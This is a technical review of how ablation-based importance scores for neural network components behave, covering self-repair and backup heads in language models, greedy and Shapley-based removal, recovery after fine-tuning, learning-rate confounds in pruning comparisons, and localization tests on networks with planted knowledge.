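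Part of the compensation came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading word but lowered it less when an attention layer that supported the word was removed. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two mechanisms together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. The compensation tracked the direct effect most closely at layer 23, where a linear fit explained 92 per cent of the variance. Almost all the compensation at that layer came from MLP layers.

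Earlier researchers had suspected that networks learn to compensate for missing components because of dropout, a training method that switches off random units, but McGrath and colleagues studied a model trained without it. They suggest that training itself might occasionally break components and so reward robustness, though they call this conjecture. The study removed whole layers and used one kind of prompt, so it doesn't show how much single heads or weights compensate for one another.

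Compensation can change a ranking when it is greater for some heads than for others. If head A directly adds 1.0 to a logit, but later layers restore 70 per cent of that when the head is removed, its ablation effect is 0.3. It then ranks below head B, which adds 0.5 and has no compensation. This ranking correctly shows which head's removal would lower the logit more, but not which head directly adds more to it.

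### Self-repair in single heads

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads in several families of models and measured the effects on general text. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the remaining 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from one word to the next. On some words it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

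Some of this repair comes from the normalisation step before the logits, which divides the combined output of all the layers by its overall size. Removing a head usually shrinks that output, so the division amplifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this restores about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. How often the total shrinks depends on what replaces the head's output. On the words where one head of Pythia-160M had its largest direct effects, replacing its output with zeros shrank the total every time, while resampling did so 91 per cent of the time.

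Much of the remaining self-repair comes from a small number of neurons that act as erasers. In Llama-7B, the most active of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer offset at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases tested. In Pythia-160M, different neurons did this on different prompts, and no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16 per cent of the words examined. Rushing and Nanda conclude that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

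They are less worried about its effect on circuit research. A few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate of their importance will usually leave them near the top of the ranking. Components close to the cut-off are more likely to end up on the wrong side of it.

### Backups that single removals miss

The best-studied case of compensation is indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Three attention heads, called name movers, copy the correct name to the output. *Copy Suppression* (2023) measured how much each later head's contribution changed when these three were removed. Two heads that normally lower the correct name's score accounted for 39 per cent of the compensation.

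Other heads act as backups. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the intact model's logit for the correct name exceeds its logit for the wrong one by 2.57. Removing the three name movers reduces this margin only to 2.29, because the contribution of eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the backups at their normal outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backups' increased contribution was sustaining the behaviour.

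Ranking heads by single removals barely distinguishes these backups from other heads. It places a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen one of the 133 other candidate heads 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Gong and colleagues instead measure each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers removed, and rank heads by the increase. This places the backup higher 94 per cent of the time. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage, instead of the name movers, gave only about 40 per cent, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is damaged.

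The method works less well where nobody has already mapped the backups. In 12 further tests on several mechanisms, the average rank correlation between the increase in a head's effect and the amount of repair it carried out was only 0.12, though the correlation was positive in 11 of them.

The most recent study, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), disputes the idea that anything switches on. The researchers asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the right answer. The researchers changed the signal from these neurons in steps, from its normal value to its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and measured how much 81 later units contributed at each step.

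Ahmad and colleagues found nearly straight lines, whereas a backup that switches on when the signal disappears would show a flat line and then a rise. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units, of which 52 worked against the core neurons and 16 worked with them. Lines fitted to three steps also predicted the steps between them fairly well, explaining 65 to 91 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. On this account, the opposing units are already active in the intact model, and removing the core neurons only removes what those units oppose. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the change, but swapping a signal for its opposite does not necessarily shrink the total output the way deleting a head does.

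The researchers studied one kind of question, read the answer at a single word, and chose units whose outputs favour or suppress words about truth and falsehood. The 52 to 16 split is therefore weak evidence about networks in general. They also tested GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads they could reach there followed a straight line, and all seven were opposing heads.

Whether compensation is gradual or sudden matters for importance scores. Suppose component P adds 1 to a logit and component N always subtracts 70% of what P adds. The gradient passes through N, so the first-order score for P is 0.3, which equals the effect of removing P. If N were instead a backup that stayed inactive until P was removed and then added 1, the score would be 1 and the measured effect 0. Proportional compensation therefore doesn't prevent scores from matching the effects of single removals. It still creates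 an interaction, because removing N alone raises the logit by 0.7, while removing N after P changes nothing.

### Greedy and exhaustive oracles

An oracle ranking built from single removals ignores interactions, so it isn't the best guide to removing a set. An exhaustive oracle tries removing every set of the required size and picks the one whose removal does the least damage. A greedy oracle removes the parameter whose removal does the least damage, measures the remaining parameters again in the damaged network, and repeats.

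Molchanov and colleagues compared the exhaustive and greedy oracles in their 2019 paper. They used LeNet3, a small image network, and pruned only the 16 filters in its first layer, without retraining. To choose eight filters to remove, the exhaustive oracle takes 12,870 runs, one for each possible set, while the greedy oracle takes 16 + 15 + … + 9 = 100. Over 30 seeds, the exhaustive oracle was not significantly better when only a few filters were removed. Molchanov and colleagues limit their conclusion to such small changes, and they tested only one layer of a small network, so the result doesn't show that the greedy order is optimal for heavy pruning.

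Greedy removal handles redundancy well. Suppose the network that outputs max(a, b) has a third parameter, c, and removing c has an effect of 0.1. To remove two parameters, a fixed ranking selects a and b because each has a single effect of 0, but removing both has an effect of 1. The greedy oracle removes a first. Removing b would now have an effect of 1, so the oracle removes c instead, for a total effect of only 0.1.

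The greedy oracle does worse with parameters that are useful only together. Suppose two of the three parameters A, B and C must be removed. Removing A lowers performance by 0.1, while B and C jointly contribute 0.2 and neither works without the other. The best pair to remove is B and C, which lowers performance by 0.2. The greedy oracle removes A first because A has the smallest single effect. It can't put A back, so it must then remove B or C, which brings the total drop to 0.3.

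When Molchanov and colleagues pruned ResNet-18, rankings computed once at the start did clearly worse than the greedy oracle, which measures again after each step. This was true even when the fixed ranking came from measured effects. The measured effect of removing each filter alone was correct at first but became out of date as other filters were removed.

### Tests that catch interactions

The table gives the number of forward passes over the test set for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, excluding the pass for the intact model.

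| Test | Passes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Single removals | 144 | A head's effect with every other head present |
| 100 random groups, plus single removals | 244 | Whether the single effects add up |
| Single removals with and without a chosen set of three heads | 283 | How a head's effect changes when that set is missing |
| Every pair | 10,296 | Which pairs interact |
| Measuring again after each removal, until none are left | 10,440 | A head's effect given what has already gone |
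| Shapley values from 100 random orders | 14,400 | A head's average effect over many stages of damage |
| Every set of eight | 3.8 trillion | The least damaging set of eight |

The random-group test takes the least computation of the checks on sets. The experimenter removes a random group of parameters, about as large as the set in the final claim, measures the joint damage, and compares it with the sum of the group's scores. After 100 groups, the correlation between the two shows whether the scores predict which groups do more damage when removed. The average gap shows whether the joint damage is larger than the sum. To find out why the two differ, the experimenter can add up the measured effects of removing each parameter in a group alone. If those sums also differ from the joint damage, the parameters interact, and if only the summed scores differ from it, the scores are inaccurate.

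Lubana, Trivedi and colleagues (2020), in *OrthoReg*, ran this test on the filters of VGG-13, an image network, with 100 trials and groups of 10 to 40 per cent of all filters. For large groups, the correlation between the filters' summed importance scores and the damage from removing them together fell almost to zero. The correlation stayed high in a version of the network trained to make its filters orthogonal, so that their weights overlap as little as possible. This supports their explanation that similar filters compensate for one another.

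However, Lubana and colleagues' test squared the changes in loss, and the square of a joint change generally differs from the sum of the squared single changes, even when the filters don't interact. Suppose removing either of two non-interacting filters raises the loss by 0.3. Removing both raises it by 0.6, which gives a square of 0.36, while the squared single changes sum to 0.18. If removing one filter instead lowers the loss by 0.3, the joint change is 0, but the squares still sum to 0.18. Lubana and colleagues attribute the difference to a correlation between filters, but it is a cross term that appears whenever both single changes are non-zero. Comparing signed changes avoids the problem because, without interaction, the single changes sum to the joint change.

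Tests that remove random groups of parameters from the whole network can also miss interactions among the low-ranked ones, because a few very important parameters will dominate the damage. A test of whether the lowest-ranked half is safe to delete should therefore draw its groups from that half.

Rescoring after each removal takes less computation with a gradient score than with measured effects, because one set of backward passes updates every score. Removing several parameters between updates reduces the computation further. Lubana and colleagues count 42 rounds to remove 84 per cent of ResNet-34's filters at 2 per cent per round. A parameter's place in the resulting order depends on which parameters were removed before it. In the network that outputs max(a, b), whichever of a and b is removed first has an effect of 0 and the other then has an effect of 1, and a tiny amount of noise can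 decide which is removed first. The order is useful for pruning, but it can't show that b matters and a doesn't.

Shapley values remove this dependence by averaging. In game theory, they divide a team's winnings among its members. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) applies them to neurons, in order to find those responsible for a network's successes and failures, including biased predictions. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) likewise scores neurons by their average contribution over sets of other neurons. For removals, the value of parameter i is

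φᵢ = the average, over all orders of removal, of Δ(S and i) − Δ(S),

where S is the set of parameters that came before i in the order. With max(a, b), a costs 0 if it goes first and 1 if it goes second, so its value is ½, and so is b's. The values always add up to the effect of removing everything. If the loss is quadratic, they equal the integrated gradients computed from an all-zero network.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires measuring every subset of the parameters, and there are 65,536 subsets of 16 filters and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets of 144 heads. *Neuron Shapley* therefore estimates the values with an adaptive algorithm. A simpler method is to draw random orders and remove the parameters one at a time in each order, which gives one measurement per parameter per order. In the example, the measurements for parameter *a* have a standard deviation of ½, so averaging over 100 orders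 gives a standard error of 0.05.

A Shapley value doesn't show whether a parameter is safe to delete. Both parameters get ½ whether the network outputs max(a, b) or min(a, b), but removing either one does nothing in the first case and destroys the output in the second. The average also includes many networks that nobody would use. When heads are removed in random order, a language model may already be producing nonsense by the halfway point, so later removals reveal little about how the intact model works. The experimenter can limit the average to early removals, such as the first 10 per cent. The results then no longer add up to the effect of removing everything, but they describe networks that are still close to the original.

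## Immediate damage or recoverability after fine-tuning

Engineers who prune a network usually fine-tune the remaining weights before using it, which can repair much of the damage. The effect of a removal can therefore be measured by the loss immediately afterward or by the loss after fine-tuning. An importance score can predict the immediate loss well but the loss after fine-tuning badly.

Suppose a network has three weights and the loss ½·(a + b − 4)² + ½·(c − 1)². Training has set a and b to 2 and c to 1, so the loss is 0. Removing a raises the loss to 2, but if training then continues with a fixed at zero, b grows to 4 and the loss returns to 0. Removing c raises the loss by only 0.5, but no other weight affects the second term, so further training cannot reduce the loss.

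| Weight removed | Loss just after removal | Loss after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0 |
| b | 2 | 0 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two columns rank the weights in opposite orders, and both are correct because they measure different things. The loss just after removal measures how much the current network relies on each weight. It is the right ground truth for a claim that certain weights carry out a behaviour, because weight a contributed half of that behaviour before its removal, even though weight b can learn to replace it. It is also the right ground truth for a pruned network that nobody will retrain.

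The loss after retraining shows what a network of this kind cannot do without. An engineer who plans to fine-tune before deployment should delete a and keep c. (The backup heads in the previous section compensated without any training, so their effect is already part of the immediate damage.)

Recoverability can be expressed as the share of the damage that retraining repairs:

recoverability = (loss just after removal − loss after retraining) / (loss just after removal − original loss).

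It is 1 for a and 0 for c. Unlike the immediate damage, it has no single value for a given mask and test set, because it also depends on the length, data and settings of the retraining.

### Early evidence from three image networks

In 2020 Laurent and colleagues measured both immediate damage and recoverability after fine-tuning for four scores: magnitude, Optimal Brain Damage, the first-order score |g·w|, and a score combining the first- and second-order Taylor terms. They tested a small fully connected network that recognises handwritten digits and two larger networks, VGG11 and an 18-layer ResNet, that classify CIFAR-10 images. They removed 98.85 per cent of the weights from the first network and 95.6 per cent from the other two, with five seeds each.

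Because Taylor scores are accurate only for small changes, Laurent and colleagues removed the weights in up to 140 steps and recomputed the scores after each one, without retraining in between. If every step removes the same share of the remaining weights, reaching 95.6 per cent sparsity in 140 steps requires removing about 2.2 per cent of them at a time. They also tried adding a penalty to the scores to discourage the removal of large weights.

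Pruning in smaller steps drastically reduced the immediate damage. When Optimal Brain Damage pruned all the selected weights in one step with no penalty, the loss diverged for all five seeds. The number of steps makes no difference to magnitude pruning, since removing some weights doesn't change the size of the others.

The table gives the rise in validation error, in percentage points, just after pruning and after fine-tuning. Each figure is the best result across the numbers of steps and penalties that Laurent and colleagues tried.

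| Score | Digits network | VGG11 | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 72.1 / 2.4 | 56.2 / 0.2 | 74.1 / 0.2 |
| Optimal Brain Damage | 64.9 / 2.0 | 18.8 / −0.1 | 49.1 / 0.2 |
| First-order | 16.4 / 1.9 | 5.9 / −0.3 | 26.8 / 0.1 |
| Both Taylor terms | 15.2 / 1.9 | 5.9 / −0.1 | 21.5 / 0.2 |

In the ResNet, the two Taylor terms together beat magnitude by more than 50 points before fine-tuning but had no advantage afterward. In both photograph networks, the difference in training loss between these two scores disappeared after one epoch. Across all runs, the Spearman correlation between the immediate change in loss and the final rise in error was 0.67 for the digits network, 0.27 for VGG11 and 0.20 for the ResNet.

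Poor fine-tuning settings might have caused the low correlations, so Laurent and colleagues tried nine combinations of learning rate (the size of the training steps) and weight decay. The best combination improved the final networks but did not raise the correlation.

Small differences between results after fine-tuning also limit the correlation, because they leave little for any score to predict. The best results for the two photograph networks lie within half a point of each other, and the spread between seeds is 0.1 to 0.2 points, so much of the difference may be noise. For an engineer, this means the choice among these four scores hardly matters if a full round of fine-tuning follows.

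The choice of mask still mattered after fine-tuning. When Laurent and colleagues removed weights at random across the whole network, the fine-tuned digits network had an error of 47 per cent, and the other two networks did no better than chance. However, beating random removal across the whole network doesn't show that the scores ranked weights well within each layer.

The immediate damage can predict the final result only at sparsities where some masks recover better than others. VGG11 had enough capacity to return to its original performance with 89.3 per cent of its weights removed, but with 98.6 per cent removed, every score produced a network that performed at chance.

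### 37,000 pruned networks

Feng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, ran a much larger test, with about 37,000 trained networks. They define oracle pruning as choosing the mask with the lowest training loss just after removal. They removed many different sets of filters from the same network, recorded the training loss each time, retrained each pruned network and measured its accuracy on test data.

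Feng and colleagues then computed Kendall's tau between the immediate loss and the final accuracy. A negative tau supports oracle pruning, because it means that less damaged networks tend to finish more accurate. At a tau of −0.5, the less damaged network finishes more accurate in 75 per cent of pairs. They count oracle pruning as valid only if tau is below −0.2 and the p-value is below 0.05.

Their smallest network, LeNet5-Mini, recognises handwritten digits and has ten filters in each layer. There are only 252 ways to remove half the filters in one layer, so they could try them all. The table gives tau for pruning a single layer.

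| Share of the layer's filters removed | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.60 | −0.76 | −0.71 |
| 50% | −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.60 |
| 70% | −0.19 | −0.44 | −0.19 |
| 80% | +0.24 | −0.44 | −0.09 |

Removing half of each layer in a pair gave −0.05, −0.01 and −0.26 for the three possible pairs, and removing half of each of the three layers gave −0.14. These figures must come from samples of the possible masks, because even two layers allow 63,504 masks, more than the number of networks in the whole study.

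For larger networks, Feng and colleagues removed a random half of the filters, or of the attention heads and MLP neurons, in almost every layer they pruned. They also report two simpler measures. The anomaly ratio is the share of masks that gave better results after fine-tuning than the mask with the lowest immediate loss. The counterexample ratio is the share of pairs in which the network with less immediate damage performed worse after fine-tuning.

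| Network | Task | Tau | Other measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet56 | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 0.02 | Anomaly ratio 25.3% |
| VGG19 | CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 0.01 | Anomaly ratio 71.2% |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.19 | Anomaly ratio 36.9% |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | ImageNet | 0.16 | Counterexample ratio 58% |

None of the four has the clearly negative tau that a useful oracle would give. Feng and colleagues also gave LeNet5-Mini harder tasks, using pictures of clothing and Japanese characters, and made the network deeper or wider. Each change weakened the correlation. They conclude that growing task complexity has made oracle pruning invalid, and that scores derived from it "may be groundless from the beginning".

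They exempt methods that skip retraining, such as SparseGPT, where the immediate damage is also the final damage.

They also tried judging masks after a short retraining rather than just after pruning. They retrained each network for 10 per cent of the usual number of epochs, with the learning-rate schedule shortened in proportion. Accuracy after this short retraining correlated highly with accuracy after the full one, so a mask's recoverability can be estimated with about a tenth of the computation, at least when the short and full runs follow the same recipe.

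### How far the study supports its conclusion

The anomaly ratio depends on the final accuracy of a single mask, the one with the lowest immediate loss, so it is a weak comparison with random pruning. If immediate loss were unrelated to final accuracy, that mask would be an ordinary random mask, and its ratio would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. A ratio at least as high as VGG19's 71.2 per cent would then occur 29 per cent of the time, and one at least as low as ResNet56's 25.3 per cent would occur about a quarter of the time. The VGG19 result is therefore no evidence that oracle pruning is worse than random pruning, and the ResNet56 result is hardly any evidence that it is better.

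The lowest-loss mask isn't the true oracle in these networks either. Halving the first layer in each of ResNet56's 27 blocks allows about 10²⁸⁰ masks, so the best of 1,000 random masks may do far more damage than the best possible one.

The vision transformer's counterexample ratio gives no information beyond its tau, because without ties tau is always twice the ratio minus 1. Ten masks give 45 pairs. The less damaged network finished worse in 26 of them and better in 19, so the ratio is 26/45 = 0.58 and tau is (26 − 19)/45 = 0.16.

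Ten masks is also a very small sample. Even with no relationship, tau would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.25, and the study reports a p-value of 0.60 for this correlation. The mask with the lowest immediate loss finished third out of ten, which gives an anomaly ratio of 20 per cent, lower than any of the three in the table.

A more serious problem is that the small differences between the immediate losses mean little. Before retraining, the ten pruned transformers had losses between 6.98 and 7.07, all worse than the 6.91 (ln 1000) of a classifier that gives each of 1,000 classes the same probability. After 300 epochs of retraining, their accuracies ranged from 74.1 to 76.3 per cent. The result shows that immediate loss doesn't predict recovery when pruning damages networks this badly, but it leaves open whether immediate damage would predict recovery at a sparsity where the pruned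 networks still work.

The same floor may explain why tau weakened in LeNet5-Mini as Feng and colleagues removed more filters.

Random masks at a single sparsity may also be too similar in the damage they cause. If the effects of removing single filters add up and have a standard deviation equal to their mean, removing a random half of ten filters causes total damage that varies by about 32 per cent from one mask to the next. With 1,008 filters, the number in the pruned layers of ResNet56, it varies by only about 3 per cent, because the differences between filters average out. Widening LeNet5-Mini's first layer would narrow the range in the same way, so the weaker correlation there may have nothing to do with complexity.

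A narrow range lowers a correlation even when the underlying relationship is unchanged. If immediate damage and final accuracy correlate at r over a wide range of masks, and a sample covers only a fraction u of that spread, the correlation in the sample is

r·u / √(1 − r² + r²·u²),

assuming a straight-line relationship with the same scatter everywhere. A correlation of 0.9 falls to 0.20 when u is a tenth. Importance scores exist to find masks far outside the range of random ones, and a sample of random masks can't show whether the immediate loss is a good guide there.

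A narrow range of immediate damage can't be the whole explanation for the weak correlations. Laurent and colleagues used masks derived from scores, and the immediate damage varied enormously, yet the correlations in the photograph networks were only 0.20 and 0.27. The 10 per cent result also shows that the differences in final accuracy aren't just noise, because a short retraining run couldn't have predicted noise.

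Feng and colleagues also correlated the total score of the removed parameters with the final accuracy in ResNet50. Tau was −0.006 for magnitude (p = 0.91) and 0.046 for a first-order Taylor score (p = 0.39). These p-values imply a standard error of about 0.05, so neither tau is distinguishable from zero or from the other. The correlations with the final test loss, 0.038 and −0.009, are no clearer. The results are therefore weak evidence for their interpretation that magnitude behaves as expected and the Taylor score doesn't.

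They also compared four ways of removing weights from TinyLLaVA-3.1B, a model that answers questions about images. After retraining, the two masks with the lowest immediate losses, 1.16 and 1.17, scored lower on average than the two with losses of 1.24 and 1.35. However, the published averages divide the sum of five test scores by four. Dividing by five gives 61.0 per cent for the first two and 61.4 for the others. With only one retraining run per mask, a gap of 0.4 points is too small to show which masks recover better.

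Immediate loss did not predict the final result any better when weights were removed in stages. Feng and colleagues pruned ResNet50 in five rounds with retraining after each, under two learning-rate schedules, and correlated the immediate loss at each round with the final loss and accuracy. Only one of the 20 correlations had a p-value below 0.05, the number expected by chance, and in that one a higher immediate loss went with a better final result.

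Together, the two studies make a good case that a low immediate loss doesn't identify the mask that recovers best after long retraining, at least in image networks at high sparsity. But they don't justify the word "groundless", because the smallest network had taus as strong as −0.76 at light pruning, and none of the larger networks had a comparable test in which it still worked after pruning.

### The learning-rate confound

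A comparison of masks after retraining measures the effects of both the masks and the retraining. In the three-weight network, once a is removed, each training step moves b from 2 toward 4. Ten steps repair 88 per cent of the damage at a learning rate of 0.1, but only 18 per cent at 0.01. Someone who used 0.1 for one mask and 0.01 for another would credit the first mask with extra recovery that came from the higher learning rate.

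Wang, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?*, measured how large this difference can get. They trained a ResNet34 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, removed the 95 per cent of filters with the smallest weights from the layers they pruned, and retrained the rest. The intact network reached 84.6 per cent accuracy. The rows of the table differ only in the retraining, since the pruning procedure and its timing in training were the same for all of them.

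| Epochs before and after pruning | Higher rate | Lower rate | Lower rate with extra epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 90 | 79.6% (0.1) | 77.6% (0.01) | 79.6% (60 more) |
| 60 and 60 | 77.8% (0.01) | 70.5% (0.001) | 77.3% (180 more) |
| 30 after 90 | 75.2% (0.01) | 29.9% (0.0001) | 78.2% (1,485 more) |

The choice of learning rate makes a difference of up to 45 points. The gap shrinks or disappears when the slower runs get enough extra epochs, and in the last row the slow run overtakes the fast one. Wang and colleagues conclude that the higher rate reaches the same quality sooner but doesn't lead to better networks. Pruning makes a network harder to train, so it needs more or larger steps to converge. With a small rate and a fixed number of epochs, training stops too early.

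The effect depends on how much the experimenter removes. With only 10 per cent of the filters removed, the lower of the two rates in the middle row gave 84.2 per cent and the higher gave 83.7 per cent. A recipe that is fair at low sparsity can therefore be badly unfair at high sparsity, or to a more heavily damaged mask at the same sparsity.

Published comparisons often ignore differences in retraining. Wang and colleagues list papers that retrained pruned ResNets for anything from 20 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001 to 180 epochs starting at 0.01. They pruned a ResNet50 with one of the simplest methods, removing the filters with the smallest total weight, and retrained it on ImageNet for 90 epochs. The network reached 75.2 per cent accuracy and ran 2.3 times faster. With the first-order score of Molchanov and colleagues, the published result is 74.5 per cent accuracy at a speed-up of 1.8,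 after about 25 epochs. Because the retraining differed, these results don't show which score ranks filters better.

According to Wang and colleagues, researchers usually compare pruning methods by starting from the same trained network and comparing the final accuracies. They argue that a fair comparison also requires the same retraining schedule. When two papers recommend different schedules, Wang and colleagues suggest testing each method with both schedules. If one method is more accurate with both, its advantage probably comes from the pruning. If each method is more accurate with its own schedule, pruning and retraining interact, and no one can attribute the result to the ranking alone.

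The confound also affects any correlation between immediate and final damage. With no retraining the two are identical, so the correlation is 1. As retraining gets longer, the final result depends less on the starting point. Immediate damage can therefore predict the outcome well after brief retraining at a low learning rate, but not after longer retraining of the same masks. The 10 per cent shortcut has the same weakness, because a run at too low a learning rate may perform very poorly after 30 epochs and still end up ahead.

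### Retraining in language models

In large language models, other importance scores lose part of their advantage over magnitude after a modest adjustment to the weights that remain. In *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025) adjusted these weights one transformer block (an attention layer and its MLP) at a time, so that the block's outputs on a sample of text matched those of the intact model.

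After Wanda removed half of LLaMA-3-8B's weights, this repair lowered perplexity from 9.14 to 7.68 in 1.4 hours. Fine-tuning through small added matrices reached 7.70, but took 19 hours and 64 times as much text. Across models of up to 72 billion parameters, the gap between simple and sophisticated scores after the repair was smaller for larger models. Wagner and colleagues infer that part of the sophisticated scores' advantage came from compensating for the missing repair. A new score that beats magnitude before any repair may therefore be much less useful to an engineer who has an hour or two for repair.

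After longer retraining, a pruned network's accuracy may depend only on its shape, and not on the weights that survived pruning. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, trained a model with the architecture of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words), removed half of it by several methods, and retrained it on another 50 billion. For comparison, they trained the same pruned architectures from random initial weights, once on those 50 billion tokens and once on all 250 billion. The table gives the average accuracy on eight tests for three of the methods.

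| What the method removes | Random start, 50 billion | Pruned, then 50 billion | Random start, 250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers (Minitron-depth) | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Attention heads and MLP neurons (FLAP) | 57.7% | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| Single weights (Wanda) | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% |

With equal retraining, the models that inherited weights scored 3.7 to 8.8 points higher than the model that started from random weights. With enough data, the randomly initialized model overtook the pruned model that had lost whole layers and came within 1.4 points of the other two pruned models. When Xu and colleagues removed 81 per cent of the parameters instead of half, the inherited weights no longer gave a clear advantage, even at 50 billion tokens.

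Even a complete recovery doesn't show whether the score kept the right weights if a randomly initialised network of the same shape performs at least as well as the pruned network after the same retraining. In that case, the values of the kept weights gave no advantage over random ones.

The amount of recovery also depends on what the experimenter measures. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) fits curves of performance against sparsity before and after fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, and reports that fine-tuning made language modelling much more resilient to pruning but helped question answering less. The removed weights may have held facts that the remaining weights couldn't easily relearn, or fine-tuning on plain text may train a model to predict text but do little to train it to answer questions. Fine-tuning on questions as well would help to distinguish between these explanations.

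After fine-tuning, a model can also perform better with more parameters removed than with fewer. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for writing code performed better after fine-tuning with 10 or 15 per cent of its parameters removed than with 5 per cent removed. Light pruning might be harder to recover from in this model, but chance variation between fine-tuning runs could produce the same pattern, and only repeated runs can distinguish the two explanations.

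Fine-tuning between removals changes the ranking. *Efficient Speech Translation through Model Compression and Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes removing layers from a translation model one at a time. The method selected different layers when the model was fine-tuned after every removal than when it was not. A ranking computed this way describes a series of retrained networks rather than the original one. In this case, fine-tuning once at the end also gave better translations than fine-tuning after every removal.

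### A protocol for reporting both

Retraining after every single removal is rarely practical. At one hour per run, the 4,224 filters of VGG-16 would take 176 days, and the effect of one filter after retraining would usually be smaller than the variation between runs. Recoverability is therefore better measured for whole masks, such as the lowest-ranked 30, 50 and 70 per cent of the parameters. The experimenter can proceed as follows:

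1. Start every comparison from the same trained network and remove the same number of parameters.
2. Measure the loss and the task performance just after removal, and note any mask that has reduced the network to guessing.
3. Fix the retraining budget in advance: the data, the number of epochs, the learning-rate schedule and the rule for stopping. Hold the removed weights at zero throughout, since they would otherwise grow back.
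4. Retrain with at least three seeds per mask, and measure again after 10 per cent of the budget and at the end.
5. Give random masks with the same number of removals per layer exactly the same treatment.
6. Retrain the intact network with the same recipe, and train the pruned architecture from random weights.
7. Report the results before and after retraining side by side, including the controls.

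A fixed fine-tuning schedule can disadvantage masks that do more immediate damage, as the ResNet34 results suggest. A random mask often does more immediate damage than one chosen by a score, so the pruned network may need a higher learning rate or more epochs to converge. To guard against this, the experimenter can try the same few learning rates for every mask, choose the best for each on validation data, and check that accuracy has stopped rising before the learning rate drops. If the score's advantage over random masks shrinks as the fine-tuning budget grows, the report should give the advantage at each budget, not only at the largest.

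Retraining networks pruned with random masks shows whether the ranking still matters after recovery. Suppose a score's mask leaves accuracy at 80 per cent and a random mask leaves it at 40 per cent, but both reach 92 per cent after retraining. The ranking predicted which weights the present network uses, but it gives no advantage after retraining at this sparsity and budget. Without the random mask, the recovery from 80 to 92 per cent would look like evidence that the score had found the dispensable weights.

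Fine-tuning the unpruned network as well separates the effects of pruning from those of extra training. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) examined how pruning changes a vision transformer's neurons and the explanations that standard tools give of its decisions. In 10 of 14 comparisons at 70 per cent sparsity, fine-tuning the unpruned network had at least as large an effect as pruning. Someone who compared the original network only with the pruned and fine-tuned one would have attributed to pruning changes that fine-tuning causes on its own.

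## Tests on networks whose important weights are known

An importance score and an ablation can agree and both be wrong. In the network that outputs max(a, b), for example, both can indicate that b is unimportant, but someone who built the network knows that it needs b when a is missing. Networks with a known mechanism can therefore be used to test the ablation as well as the score.

Knowledge of which weights are important has to come from outside the methods being tested. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for methods that locate knowledge in language models, rejects treating the parameters chosen by one attribution method as the true location. That would be circular, because a second method would get credit only for agreeing with the first.

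### Writing a sentence into chosen neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, created the true location themselves. They took 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and used language models whose training text was older. For each sentence they started from a fresh copy of the model and proceeded as follows:

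1. Choose 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent of the MLP neurons at random.
2. Train only the outgoing weights of those neurons, until the loss on the sentence falls below 0.05.
3. Score every neuron for its importance to that sentence, and select the top k per cent in each layer.
4. Compute the recall, which is the share of the trained neurons that the selection includes.

They compared five scores for neurons, not for individual weights:

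- Zero-out silences one neuron at a time and records the rise in loss on the sentence, which gives the oracle ranking for single removals.
- Integrated gradients follow the neurons' activations from zero to their normal values.
- Activations multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the size of its outgoing weight vector.
- Slimming learns a mask over all the neurons at once, with a penalty that pushes mask values towards zero.
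- Hard Concrete also learns a mask, but pushes each value close to either 0 or 1, because the later tests either keep a neuron or remove it.

The table gives the recall, in per cent, for tests in which the researchers trained 0.1 per cent of the neurons and selected the same number, so recall equals top-k overlap.

| Score | GPT-2 small | GPT2-XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
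| Hard Concrete | 56.4 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 46.4 |
| Slimming | 58.9 | 35.4 | 48.3 | 48.5 |
| Zero-out | 54.1 | 14.3 | 16.5 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 53.5 | 13.8 | 18.0 | 29.3 |
| Activations | 11.1 | 7.5 | 21.6 | 34.0 |
| Random | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

All five scores did far better than chance. When the selection was five times as large, Hard Concrete found 68 to 94 per cent of the trained neurons, depending on the model.

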